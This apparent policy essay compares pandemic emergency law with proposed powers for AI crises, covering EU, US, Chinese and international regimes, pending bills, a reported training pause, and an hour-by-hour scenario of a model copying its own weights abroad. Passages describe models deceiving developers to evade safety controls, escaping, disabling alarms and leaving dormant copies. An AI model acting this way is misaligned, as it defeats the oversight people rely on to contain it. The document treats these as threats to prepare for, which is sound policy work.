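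Survey evidence gives some support to the idea that trust matters. *When we talk about state capacity to deal with covid* (Besley and Dann, 2022) found an important association between COVID-19 mortality and interpersonal trust, which surveys usually measure by asking whether most people can be trusted. *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key* (Besley and Dann, 2023) argues that trust in politicians and voluntary compliance made European governments better able to respond.

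High-trust democracies were also less likely to declare emergencies, although Bjørnskov and Voigt caution that the Scandinavian countries might account for the whole effect. The surveys cited in *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* suggest that distrust of democratic governments changed very differently from country to country.

General trust is an imperfect measure of acceptance. Someone can trust the government and still object to a vaccine mandate, or distrust it and stay at home out of fear of the virus. These surveys therefore cannot show whether people would have complied less if they had known an order was unlawful.

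A government that loses public acceptance can later lose its legal powers. All fifty American governors used emergency powers during the pandemic, and many state legislatures then reduced those powers. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls the reductions a "shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection". Zhang, Warner and Meredith (2023), in *COVID-19 Mortality Rates were Higher in States that Limited Governments*, found higher death rates in states that had restricted officials' emergency authority. Those states may also have differed in vaccination, health and politics, so the new limits may explain only part of the gap.

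## Emergency powers over AI as they stand

As of December 2026, the companies that train the most capable AI models must report some serious incidents to a government, but few governments have a clear legal power to make them stop. The European Union has such a power, although it was designed to regulate a market. China has a general emergency law and has begun to extend it to AI. The United States, home to most of the leading frontier developers, relies on voluntary agreements and on old statutes that Congress wrote for other dangers. Three bills that would change this have not become law.

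A full emergency procedure has five steps: someone reports the event, someone assesses it, an authority declares an emergency, the authority gives orders, and a court or legislature reviews those orders.

| Step | European Union | United States | China | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Required for serious incidents | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027; no general federal duty | Required | Promised in the Paris Call, but not binding |
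| Assess | The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model | Voluntary | Required before many public releases, mainly for content and security | No procedure |
| Declare | No procedure for AI | No procedure for AI, though the President can declare a national emergency | General emergency law; the national plan lists AI incidents | No procedure |
| Order | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | No clear power | Regulators can suspend services that break the rules | No power |
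| Review | EU courts | Courts, if someone sues | Guidelines ask providers to assess their own response | No procedure |

### What developers must report

The European Union's AI Act places the most capable general-purpose models in a category called "systemic risk". Under Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025, the companies that provide them must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set these deadlines beside those of two American states:

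- The European Code allows two days for "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure", five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and other periods for other harms.
- California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, allows 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.
- New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours for safety incidents, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

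SB 53 also covers less urgent incidents, which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

The deadlines are short, but the definitions leave out many near misses. Under SB 53, developers must report losing control of a model only if the loss of control causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around safety controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The AI Act likewise defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. The duty to notify the WHO of an outbreak starts earlier, because a state must report an unusual event that might spread.

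California officials who receive these reports can use them to warn hospitals or the police, but SB 53 does not let anyone suspend the model. The law's main sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

### Europe's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest power over AI models in any of these laws. The Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. Although these are requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

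The usual route begins with an evaluation by the Commission's AI Office under Article 92. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt one by sending the Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. But Article 93 requires only that a restriction, withdrawal or recall be necessary and appropriate. The written conditions are therefore loosest for the most drastic measures, although EU courts would also expect those measures to be proportionate.

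Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The Act sets no expiry date for a restriction and requires no vote in the European Parliament.

These rules suit a chatbot that turns out to be unsafe after its release. They would do much less about a model that escaped control during training in California, since Article 93 covers what companies place on the European market. A recall also cannot retrieve a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

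### China's four phases

China built its present emergency system after SARS. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, and in February 2025 a new national plan put "artificial intelligence security" incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. Zhang and colleagues describe what the guidelines ask of companies:

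1. Prevention and preparedness: invest in emergency planning before anything goes wrong.
2. Monitoring and early warning: watch what goes into and comes out of a model, preferably with automated tools working in real time.
3. Response and rescue: act swiftly once an emergency begins. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: assess the response afterwards.

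The guidelines are advisory, but they are backed by binding law. Rules from 2023 require providers of services to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one.

Most of these rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues want China to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to test for dangerous capabilities and to add specified safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. These policies would fit into the first two phases. For the third, they suggest that developers suspend access to critically dangerous models and that data centres cut off the hardware a runaway model would need. The law does not yet specifically require either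 measure.

Early in 2026 Chinese regulators moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. After it spread through companies and local governments, the central authorities limited its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because they feared for data security. Restricting the state's own offices is easier than stopping a private developer. Even so, gaps in AI law might restrain Chinese officials less than similar gaps would restrain the European Commission, since Chinese local governments often confined people during COVID-19 without a statutory basis.

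### Old American statutes

An American president facing an AI crisis tomorrow would have to look for authority in laws like these:

- The Defense Production Act might let the government allocate computing capacity. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI reporting in January 2025, and most of the Act's powers run out on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if an unusual threat comes largely from abroad. It might reach a foreign model or a developer's foreign customers. It fits poorly if an American company's own model is the danger.
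- Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the President close wired communication facilities in a war or threat of war, which might cut a data centre off from the internet. In other emergencies the section mainly covers radio.
- Section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary give orders to protect the electricity grid, for up to 15 days at a time, once the President has declared a grid security emergency. If an AI system were attacking the grid, such an order might disconnect the data centre running it.

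None of these laws plainly allows an official to order a developer to stop training or using a model. The Supreme Court's rulings on evictions and vaccination suggest that judges would want clearer statutory language before they let a president halt an industry's research. A company might obey an order of doubtful legality in the first days of a crisis, but the government could not count on it.

Other countries also have general emergency laws. British ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, whose definition of an emergency includes disruption to energy supplies and communications. The Act's triple lock and its requirement for early votes in Parliament would still apply.

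### Agreements with the White House

The Trump administration has preferred agreements to regulation. In June 2026 the President signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The scheme is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

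A second order followed on 29 September, along with an industry accord on "super intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December the government's task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

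Setting deadlines by accord is much quicker than legislating, which is the best argument for it. But the accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Earlier promises have a poor record. Twenty companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them had not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

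In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory standards and independent audits.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

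| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft, with one Republican and two Democratic backers | Bill announced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December | Revised version of a July bill, led by Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who checks models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Federal safety standards, applied before a model is used even internally | Approval required before release | No binding federal safety standards |

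The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) sets it out as follows.

1. The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with weapons, acted without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes, or evaded control.
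2. Independent organisations assess the largest developers. One that finds such a risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
3. The secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of the model. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close.
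4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
5. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.
6. Congress receives every order, as well as a report on the use of the power twice a year.

A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

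This is better drafted than most of the emergency powers used in 2020, since the secretary would have to give reasons, state what would end the order and defend it at a hearing. The main weakness is that the secretary could renew an order any number of times without a vote in Congress, much as health secretaries did with the COVID-19 emergency. The requirement for a fresh finding would make renewal harder only if judges looked closely at the findings.

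The July version also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have stopped a president from avoiding the safeguards by using an older, looser law, as British ministers avoided the Civil Contingencies Act. But if the commerce secretary hesitated, nobody else in the federal government could have acted on those grounds.

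The SAFE AI Act would reach further into development. Regulators could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Its sponsors also promise "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary could issue such orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the secretary would have to decide which models to stop without most of the testing system meant to inform that decision.

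Schiff had argued in September for placing independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*; Schiff, 2026). The MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would matter most before a model is released. A danger that arises during training calls for the other kind of power, an order to stop.

Members of Congress had tried other designs earlier in the year. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

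### Promises between countries

No international body can declare an AI emergency as the WHO can declare a health emergency. The closest thing to an alert system is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta, where a crisis is most likely to begin, did not sign and so might never share an alert.

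Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That would be very fast compared with health law. Governments took more than two years to amend the International Health Regulations after the first proposals, even though they already had a treaty text, a secretariat and decades of practice. Governments have not adopted any of the proposals for an international AI alarm.

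### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

In the autumn of 2026, companies and officials had no settled procedure for AI emergencies. On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

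The pause is good evidence that a developer can stop quickly when it wants to. No regulator could have acted faster, and the company would have had to use its own controls to carry out any government order. But no federal law required OpenAI to stop, set conditions for resuming or assigned an outsider to check whether the company had met them. SB 53 might not have required a report either. If nobody was hurt, that would have depended mainly on whether the model had deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

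Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control would have to be reported even if no one was injured. The commerce secretary could have extended the pause only after finding a present or impending risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Limited internet access might not have been enough to support that finding.

### The request about cryptography

In early December the US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and payments secret. The agency also reportedly wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. According to Hashim and colleagues, the agency urged "immediate" action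 to upgrade cryptographic standards.

The companies replied publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

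One argument for slowing the research is that, if AI systems can find such weaknesses, more research might produce an attack before banks and governments have replaced the vulnerable software. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), but opposed slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

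Neither side had much help from the law. The government has no obvious legal power to order a private company to stop this kind of research. A 1951 statute lets it keep an invention secret, but only after someone has applied for a patent. A request does not have to meet a statutory test, has no expiry date and cannot be appealed, and the public learned of this one from a newspaper. The agency had reason to be discreet, because explaining the danger in detail could have helped an attacker. Any formal power to stop such work would need a way for judges and a few legislators to examine the evidence in secret.

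## Which features would carry over to an AI crisis

Most features of pandemic emergency law would be useful in an AI crisis, but nearly all would need changes. The duty to report would have to cover companies as well as governments, and someone would need the power to stop a model long before a committee could meet. The WHO's reliance on non-binding advice would not work well in the first hours of an AI crisis.

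### Plans for an AI alarm

Jon Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, which TIME first published in December 2025, is the most direct attempt to borrow from health law. Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, argues that governments already have the legal tools and need to agree how and when to use them. The International Health Regulations provide a way to raise the alarm, nuclear accident treaties require rapid notification, and cybercrime conventions keep police contact points open around the clock.

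By an AI emergency, Truby means an exceptional event in which an AI system, because of how people build or use it or because it fails, threatens serious harm in several countries and is more than any one of them could handle. His plan, which he would place within the UN, has five parts:

- common triggers and a basic severity scale;
- a global coordinator who can quickly bring together technical experts, police and disaster specialists;
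- reporting systems that let countries and companies exchange essential information in minutes;
- authenticated public messages by analogue means such as radio;
- a list of containment measures, such as slowing high-risk AI services or switching infrastructure to manual control.

Each country would also name a contact point that answers at all hours, and check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure.

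The plan's best idea is to let governments declare an emergency when they only suspect that AI is involved. The first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or hack, and proof might come late or never. The plan is weaker on containment, because Truby thinks the technical playbook already exists and what is missing is a plan for panic, diplomacy and communication. The finance blog Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) objects that this treats panic as the real risk, when some breakdowns might be impossible to fix quickly. The objection has force because engineers know how to restore a server, but nobody has much practice at recovering a model that is operating outside its developer's control.

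*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding international agreement on AI is close to impossible at present, largely because of rivalry between the United States and China, but that a crisis might briefly change this. It compares the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. Governments coordinated best in the financial crisis, which hurt all the major economies at once, spread in ways experts understood, and was handled by central banks and finance ministries that were already able to act. The paper uses COVID-19 as its example of what to avoid, because states disputed the origin of the virus, blamed one another and treated expertise as partisan.

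The paper recommends that diplomats draft treaties before the next opportunity to agree on them, as they did with an amendment on refrigerant gases that was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016. Domestically, Chatham House wants contingency powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny. These powers would let officials demand data and impose temporary restrictions. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would gain a formal role in the response.

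Drafting early is sensible and takes little effort. But by the paper's own criteria, a crisis that began with one company's model would be a bad time to seek agreement, because it would probably hurt countries unequally and give them someone to blame. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes that a coalition of committed states start building an international agency now. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the legal researcher Jianyun Huang, argues for a full treaty organisation, an idea that China formally proposed in July 2025. Huang concedes that the founding statute of the international nuclear agency took many years to conclude. Governments could set up Truby's contact points much sooner.

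### Krakovna's warning

Some people doubt that governments would respond to an alarm at all. In spring 2020, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made this argument in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. In a "slow takeoff", AI transforms the economy over several years instead of suddenly, which should give institutions time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that institutions had all three advantages with COVID-19 and that most wasted them. Lessons from SARS did not carry over to a virus that spread without symptoms, Western governments let a month of warning pass, and people were still calling the disease "just like the flu" in March. She concluded that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

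Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, replied that governments had taken about two months to act, which was too slow for the virus but would be quick enough for a danger that develops over years. He also expected the causes of misaligned AI to change little as systems improved, whereas the pandemic had produced new problems, such as those in supply chains. He added that developers can choose not to deploy a dangerous system, an option nobody has with a new virus. Shah later conceded that governments had failed at familiar problems too, so novelty did not fully explain their poor performance.

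Two months may be enough time to pass a law, but it is no help if a model escapes overnight. Shah's best point is about prevention, though emergency powers exist for when prevention fails. In a later, more encouraging comment, Krakovna said she thought governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. This suggests that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers that resemble the last one. South Korea's experience between MERS and COVID-19 suggests the same.

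### Powers that outlive the danger

Other critics fear that governments would use AI emergency powers too readily. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack the American power grid. Within hours the president invokes several old statutes and orders monitoring of all network traffic. The attack ends after 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. Rozenshtein notes that more than 40 national emergencies were already in force. In his view, emergency powers used to be limited because wars and crises ended, but AI could keep the threat permanently high. The president's own AI systems might even assess whether an emergency exists.

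Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, adds that leaders who want to rule by decree may find it irresistible to exploit or invent a crisis. Hungary's tour bus decree and the American border expulsions make this plausible. Rozenshtein overstates his case when he says that courts defer almost automatically to a president who cites an emergency. The Supreme Court blocked both the eviction ban and the vaccine rule, although neither concerned national security, where judges are more reluctant to overrule a president.

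The fear that emergency powers will become permanent is a good reason to keep them narrow, but a weak reason to have none. Without a specific law, a president acting quickly would use the broad statutes that worry Rozenshtein most. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, modelled its 2025 proposals on the country's approach to biological security. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the think tank wants ministers to be able to obtain information from AI companies, restrict access to models and "direct their actions" in a crisis. The first two powers are fairly well defined, but the third could cover almost any action unless the statute lists which ones ministers can direct.

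### How an AI crisis differs

Speed is the most obvious difference. In 2020 judges and legislators had weeks to intervene, but an AI crisis might leave them only hours. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that health and nuclear authorities learned to coordinate through decades of practice, which may be too slow or too dangerous a way to learn to handle AI crises. Some AI harms are gradual, however. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite OpenAI's figure of roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Ordinary regulation suits such harm better than emergency law because there is no clear starting point at which to declare an emergency.

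The second difference is that a few companies hold the evidence of an AI incident and also control the systems involved. The WHO could learn of the Wuhan outbreak from public reports, but an incident inside a developer's data centre might leave no public trace. Gomez and colleagues found that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. Governments have little capacity to check for themselves. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

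Rival states also have reason to hide incidents. Governments have concealed outbreaks to avoid travel bans, and disclosing an AI incident can have the further disadvantage of revealing how capable a secret model is. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that China could accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No country gains by importing an epidemic, but a rival might want to keep an escaped model.

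An order to stop training an AI model confines nobody to their home, so it should pass a proportionality test much more easily than a lockdown. This advantage shrinks as the danger grows, because containment becomes more disruptive. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts containment into three classes. The mildest isolates a single system, the middle one shuts down networks or computing across a country, and the most severe cuts off electricity and production. The last could kill people who depend on life support and would disrupt daily life far more than any COVID-19 measure did.

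Finally, an AI emergency may have no clear end. Falling case numbers show that an epidemic is fading, but a copy of a model can sit unused on a disk indefinitely. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies and start again once officials relax containment. A government could therefore always argue, perhaps sincerely, that the emergency was not over.

### Nine features judged

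| Feature | Does it transfer? | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | With changes | Companies report, and they do so before anyone is hurt |
| Protection for those who report | With changes | It covers companies and their staff as well as states |
| Independent trigger | With changes | Officials can contain an incident before the experts meet |
| Graded levels | With changes | Each level allows named measures |
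| Non-binding advice | Not for containment; with changes between states | States that ignore advice must explain why |
| Sunset clauses | With changes | Each order states what would end it |
| Legislative approval within days | Yes | Some legislators also see secret evidence |
| Open courts | With changes | Judges act within days and can hear evidence in private |
| Fixed later inquiry | With changes | Companies preserve their records from the first hour |

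A duty to notify has wide support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for research and policy, ranks the sharing of information and incidents second. The best part of the health model to copy is the short list of diseases that states must always report, however few the cases. Gomez and colleagues propose three equivalents for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. They tested their full set of eight criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted international coordination, two warranted a lower alert, and three warranted neither. One of these three was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Truby's rule about suspected involvement might have kept it under review. The test can expose gaps like this one, but ten cases are too few to prove that the criteria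 work.

A company that reports an incident is easier to protect than a state that may face travel bans for reporting an outbreak. Aviation offers a model. Its international rules, as Gomez and colleagues point out, require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. A good law would combine leniency for prompt reports with heavy penalties for concealment. It would also protect employees who report incidents themselves, because a manager may decide to stay silent. Confidentiality is harder to settle, because a company will report more readily if its rivals never find out, but those rivals may be running systems with the same fault.

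If an independent body decides when to declare an emergency, a government cannot suppress the warning to protect its own industry. But that body would depend on the developer for evidence and could not issue orders. A panel of experts should therefore decide how serious the danger is, while a national official with legal powers should be able to act before the panel reports. New Zealand's hazardous substances law already allows 48 hours of action before any declaration.

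Most early signals of an AI crisis will be ambiguous, so graded alert levels are more useful for AI than they have been for disease. When Tedros declared the COVID-19 emergency, he said the system needed a "yellow light" as well as red and green, according to Health Policy Watch's *Laws Governing Global Health Emergencies Need Reform, Experts Say*. A yellow level for AI could require developers to preserve records and keep engineers on call, without restricting anyone else. Spain's trouble with its state of alarm suggests tying each level to specific measures rather than to a type of crisis.

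Non-binding advice would fail at containment because a developer under commercial pressure can ignore it. OpenAI paused its training voluntarily in September 2026, but another company might not. Between states, though, advice may be the only option. Huang describes an improvement from civil aviation, where a country that departs from international standards must notify the aviation agency of the difference. He credits this modest rule with creating a culture of compliance. The International Health Regulations have no such rule for governments that do too little.

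A sunset clause works better on an order against a named model than on a general state of emergency, because the conditions for ending the order can be set in advance. For example, the developer might have to account for every known copy and pass an independent test. But a dangerous model should never be released by accident because an order expired. Broad network restrictions could lapse within days, while a court could keep narrow restrictions on the model for longer.

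The requirement that a legislature approve an emergency within days would carry over almost unchanged, because the vote comes after the first containment measures and so doesn't delay them. American law is far from this standard. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* describes a bill that would have ended national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. It cleared committees in both houses in December 2024 with a single vote against, but its sponsors had not reintroduced it in the next Congress. Thirty days would still be slow for a crisis that unfolds in hours. A friendly majority could also approve whatever the government asked for, as Hungary's did.

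Courts might review emergency orders on AI better than they reviewed lockdowns. An order would name a few companies with lawyers ready to challenge it, so a judge could hear the case within two days. The order should stay in force until then, because suspending it by mistake could let a model spread beyond recovery. Judges would sometimes need to hear evidence in private, but they could still publish their decision and most of their reasons.

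An inquiry scheduled in advance needs records, and Downing Street's disappearing messages show how easily they can be lost. The law should require companies to save their logs automatically. Even complete logs may not explain a model's behaviour. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page accompanying the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers usually retrain a misbehaving model without finding out exactly what went wrong. An inquiry could still establish who knew about the danger and when, which matters more for revising emergency law.

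### An escaped model, hour by hour

Suppose an unreleased model copies its own weights to rented servers in another country, but nobody has been hurt. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar event to show that a government can work out who would need to act without predicting how likely the event is.

If an AI agency copied the Regulations as they stand, and everyone used all the time allowed, the response would run like this.

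| Time | Step | Who decides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Officials learn of the event | In practice, the developer | The clock does not start until the company speaks |
| Hour 48 | Officials finish their assessment | The national government | The company has the evidence and most of the experts |
| Hour 72 | The state notifies the international agency | The national government | It may want to protect its company or its secrets |
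| Hour 120 | Consultation with the state ends | The agency's head and the state | If they disagree, the question goes to a committee |
| Day 6 or later | The committee advises and the agency's head decides | The agency's head | The resulting recommendations bind nobody |

These are maximum times, and officials who agreed could finish on the first day. Even then, nobody in the sequence has the power to freeze the rented servers. The worst problem is in the first row, where California's law might not require a report at all, since it generally counts the loss of model weights as an incident only if harm follows.

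A redesigned sequence could use the same ingredients in a different order. The times here are illustrative.

| Time | Step | Who decides | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Automatic controls stop the model and cut the data centre's outside connections | The developer, through settings a regulator has approved | A copy has already left, or the model has disabled the alarm |
| Hour 1 | The developer phones the national contact point | The company's duty manager | The company has not noticed, or hides the event |
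| Hour 3 | A 72-hour order tells cloud companies to freeze the servers and keep their logs | A duty officer at the national agency | The order has no force abroad |
| Hour 4 | Contact points in other countries receive an alert, and the host country issues its own order | The host country's agency | A rival refuses, or keeps the copy |
| Hour 24 | A panel sets the alert level and gives reasons | Independent experts | They still rely on the developer's evidence |
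| Hour 48 | A court reviews the order | A judge | The evidence is secret or too technical |
| Hour 75 | The order lapses unless renewed with a test for ending it | A minister | The minister renews it out of habit |
| Day 7 | The legislature approves the renewal or ends it | Legislators | The government controls the majority |
| Within a year | A short review reports on powers and procedures | An independent inquiry | Nobody can explain the model's behaviour |

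The early steps have precedents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named contacts at companies and agencies, with emergency phone lines like the ones American nuclear operators use to reach their regulator. Automatic controls resemble the trading halts used when a stock market falls. Gruetzemacher thinks these controls suit accidents best, because a hostile system will adapt to them and people will then have to authorise stronger measures one at a time.

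False alarms would be common, and frustrated engineers will soon switch off a control that trips every week. But interrupting one training run is far less disruptive than locking down a city, so the threshold for doing it can be low. Cutting off networks or electricity should need a minister's decision from the start, however urgent the case looks.

The fourth hour is the weakest point because no national law can freeze a server in a country that refuses to cooperate, and an international alarm would only make the refusal visible. If a copy reached several such countries, the government could only turn to diplomacy or, at worst, measures against whole networks. Truby's second article for TIME, described in the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, raises the question of who could legitimately speak for humanity if people had to negotiate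 with the system itself.

### Planning without a long record

Pandemics recur, so legislators revising health law can study SARS, influenza, MERS and COVID-19. There is hardly any record of AI crises of this kind, so a law written for an imagined crisis may fit the real one badly. Databases of AI incidents exist, but Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that these cannot measure risk without figures for how many systems are in use and what share of incidents people report. They suggest that panels of experts combine this patchy evidence with their own knowledge, much as health officials do with incomplete disease reports.

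Even a long record is no guarantee. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate a virus that spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues draw the lesson that governments should stop planning for the likeliest crisis and build abilities that would help in many different ones. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect deliberately varied scenarios. They use four kinds of threat, including loss of control and AI-assisted biological attack, and aim for eight scenarios of each kind.
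2. Rate each government ability against each scenario. Would it apply, could officials use it in time, does it have a substitute, how well would it work, and what harm would it do?
3. Choose the abilities that meet a stated goal, such as helping in most scenarios without doing serious damage.

In a trial ranking of abilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every goal. Containing a deployed model mattered in fewer scenarios but was more often decisive. The researchers treat these rankings as tentative because they rated only 13 of the 65 abilities themselves, each at most twice. The choice of scenarios can also distort the results. An earlier American planning exercise, for example, was based on 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

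This is still the best reply to the objection, because it doesn't depend on knowing which crisis will come. A contact point staffed at night and a lawful way to freeze a server would both help against a cyberattack, a stolen model or a failing power grid. Mengesha suggests testing such arrangements through a public registry, where developers, cloud companies and agencies file plans for what they would do in a given event. Officials could then find the gaps before a crisis, and a company that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

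The reply works less well for triggers, because a threshold written today may miss the first real case. A statute could therefore set the procedure, including who acts and when the legislature votes, and leave the list of triggering events to regulations that expire every year or two. Ministers would have to revise the list after each exercise and near miss, and legislators would have to approve it again.
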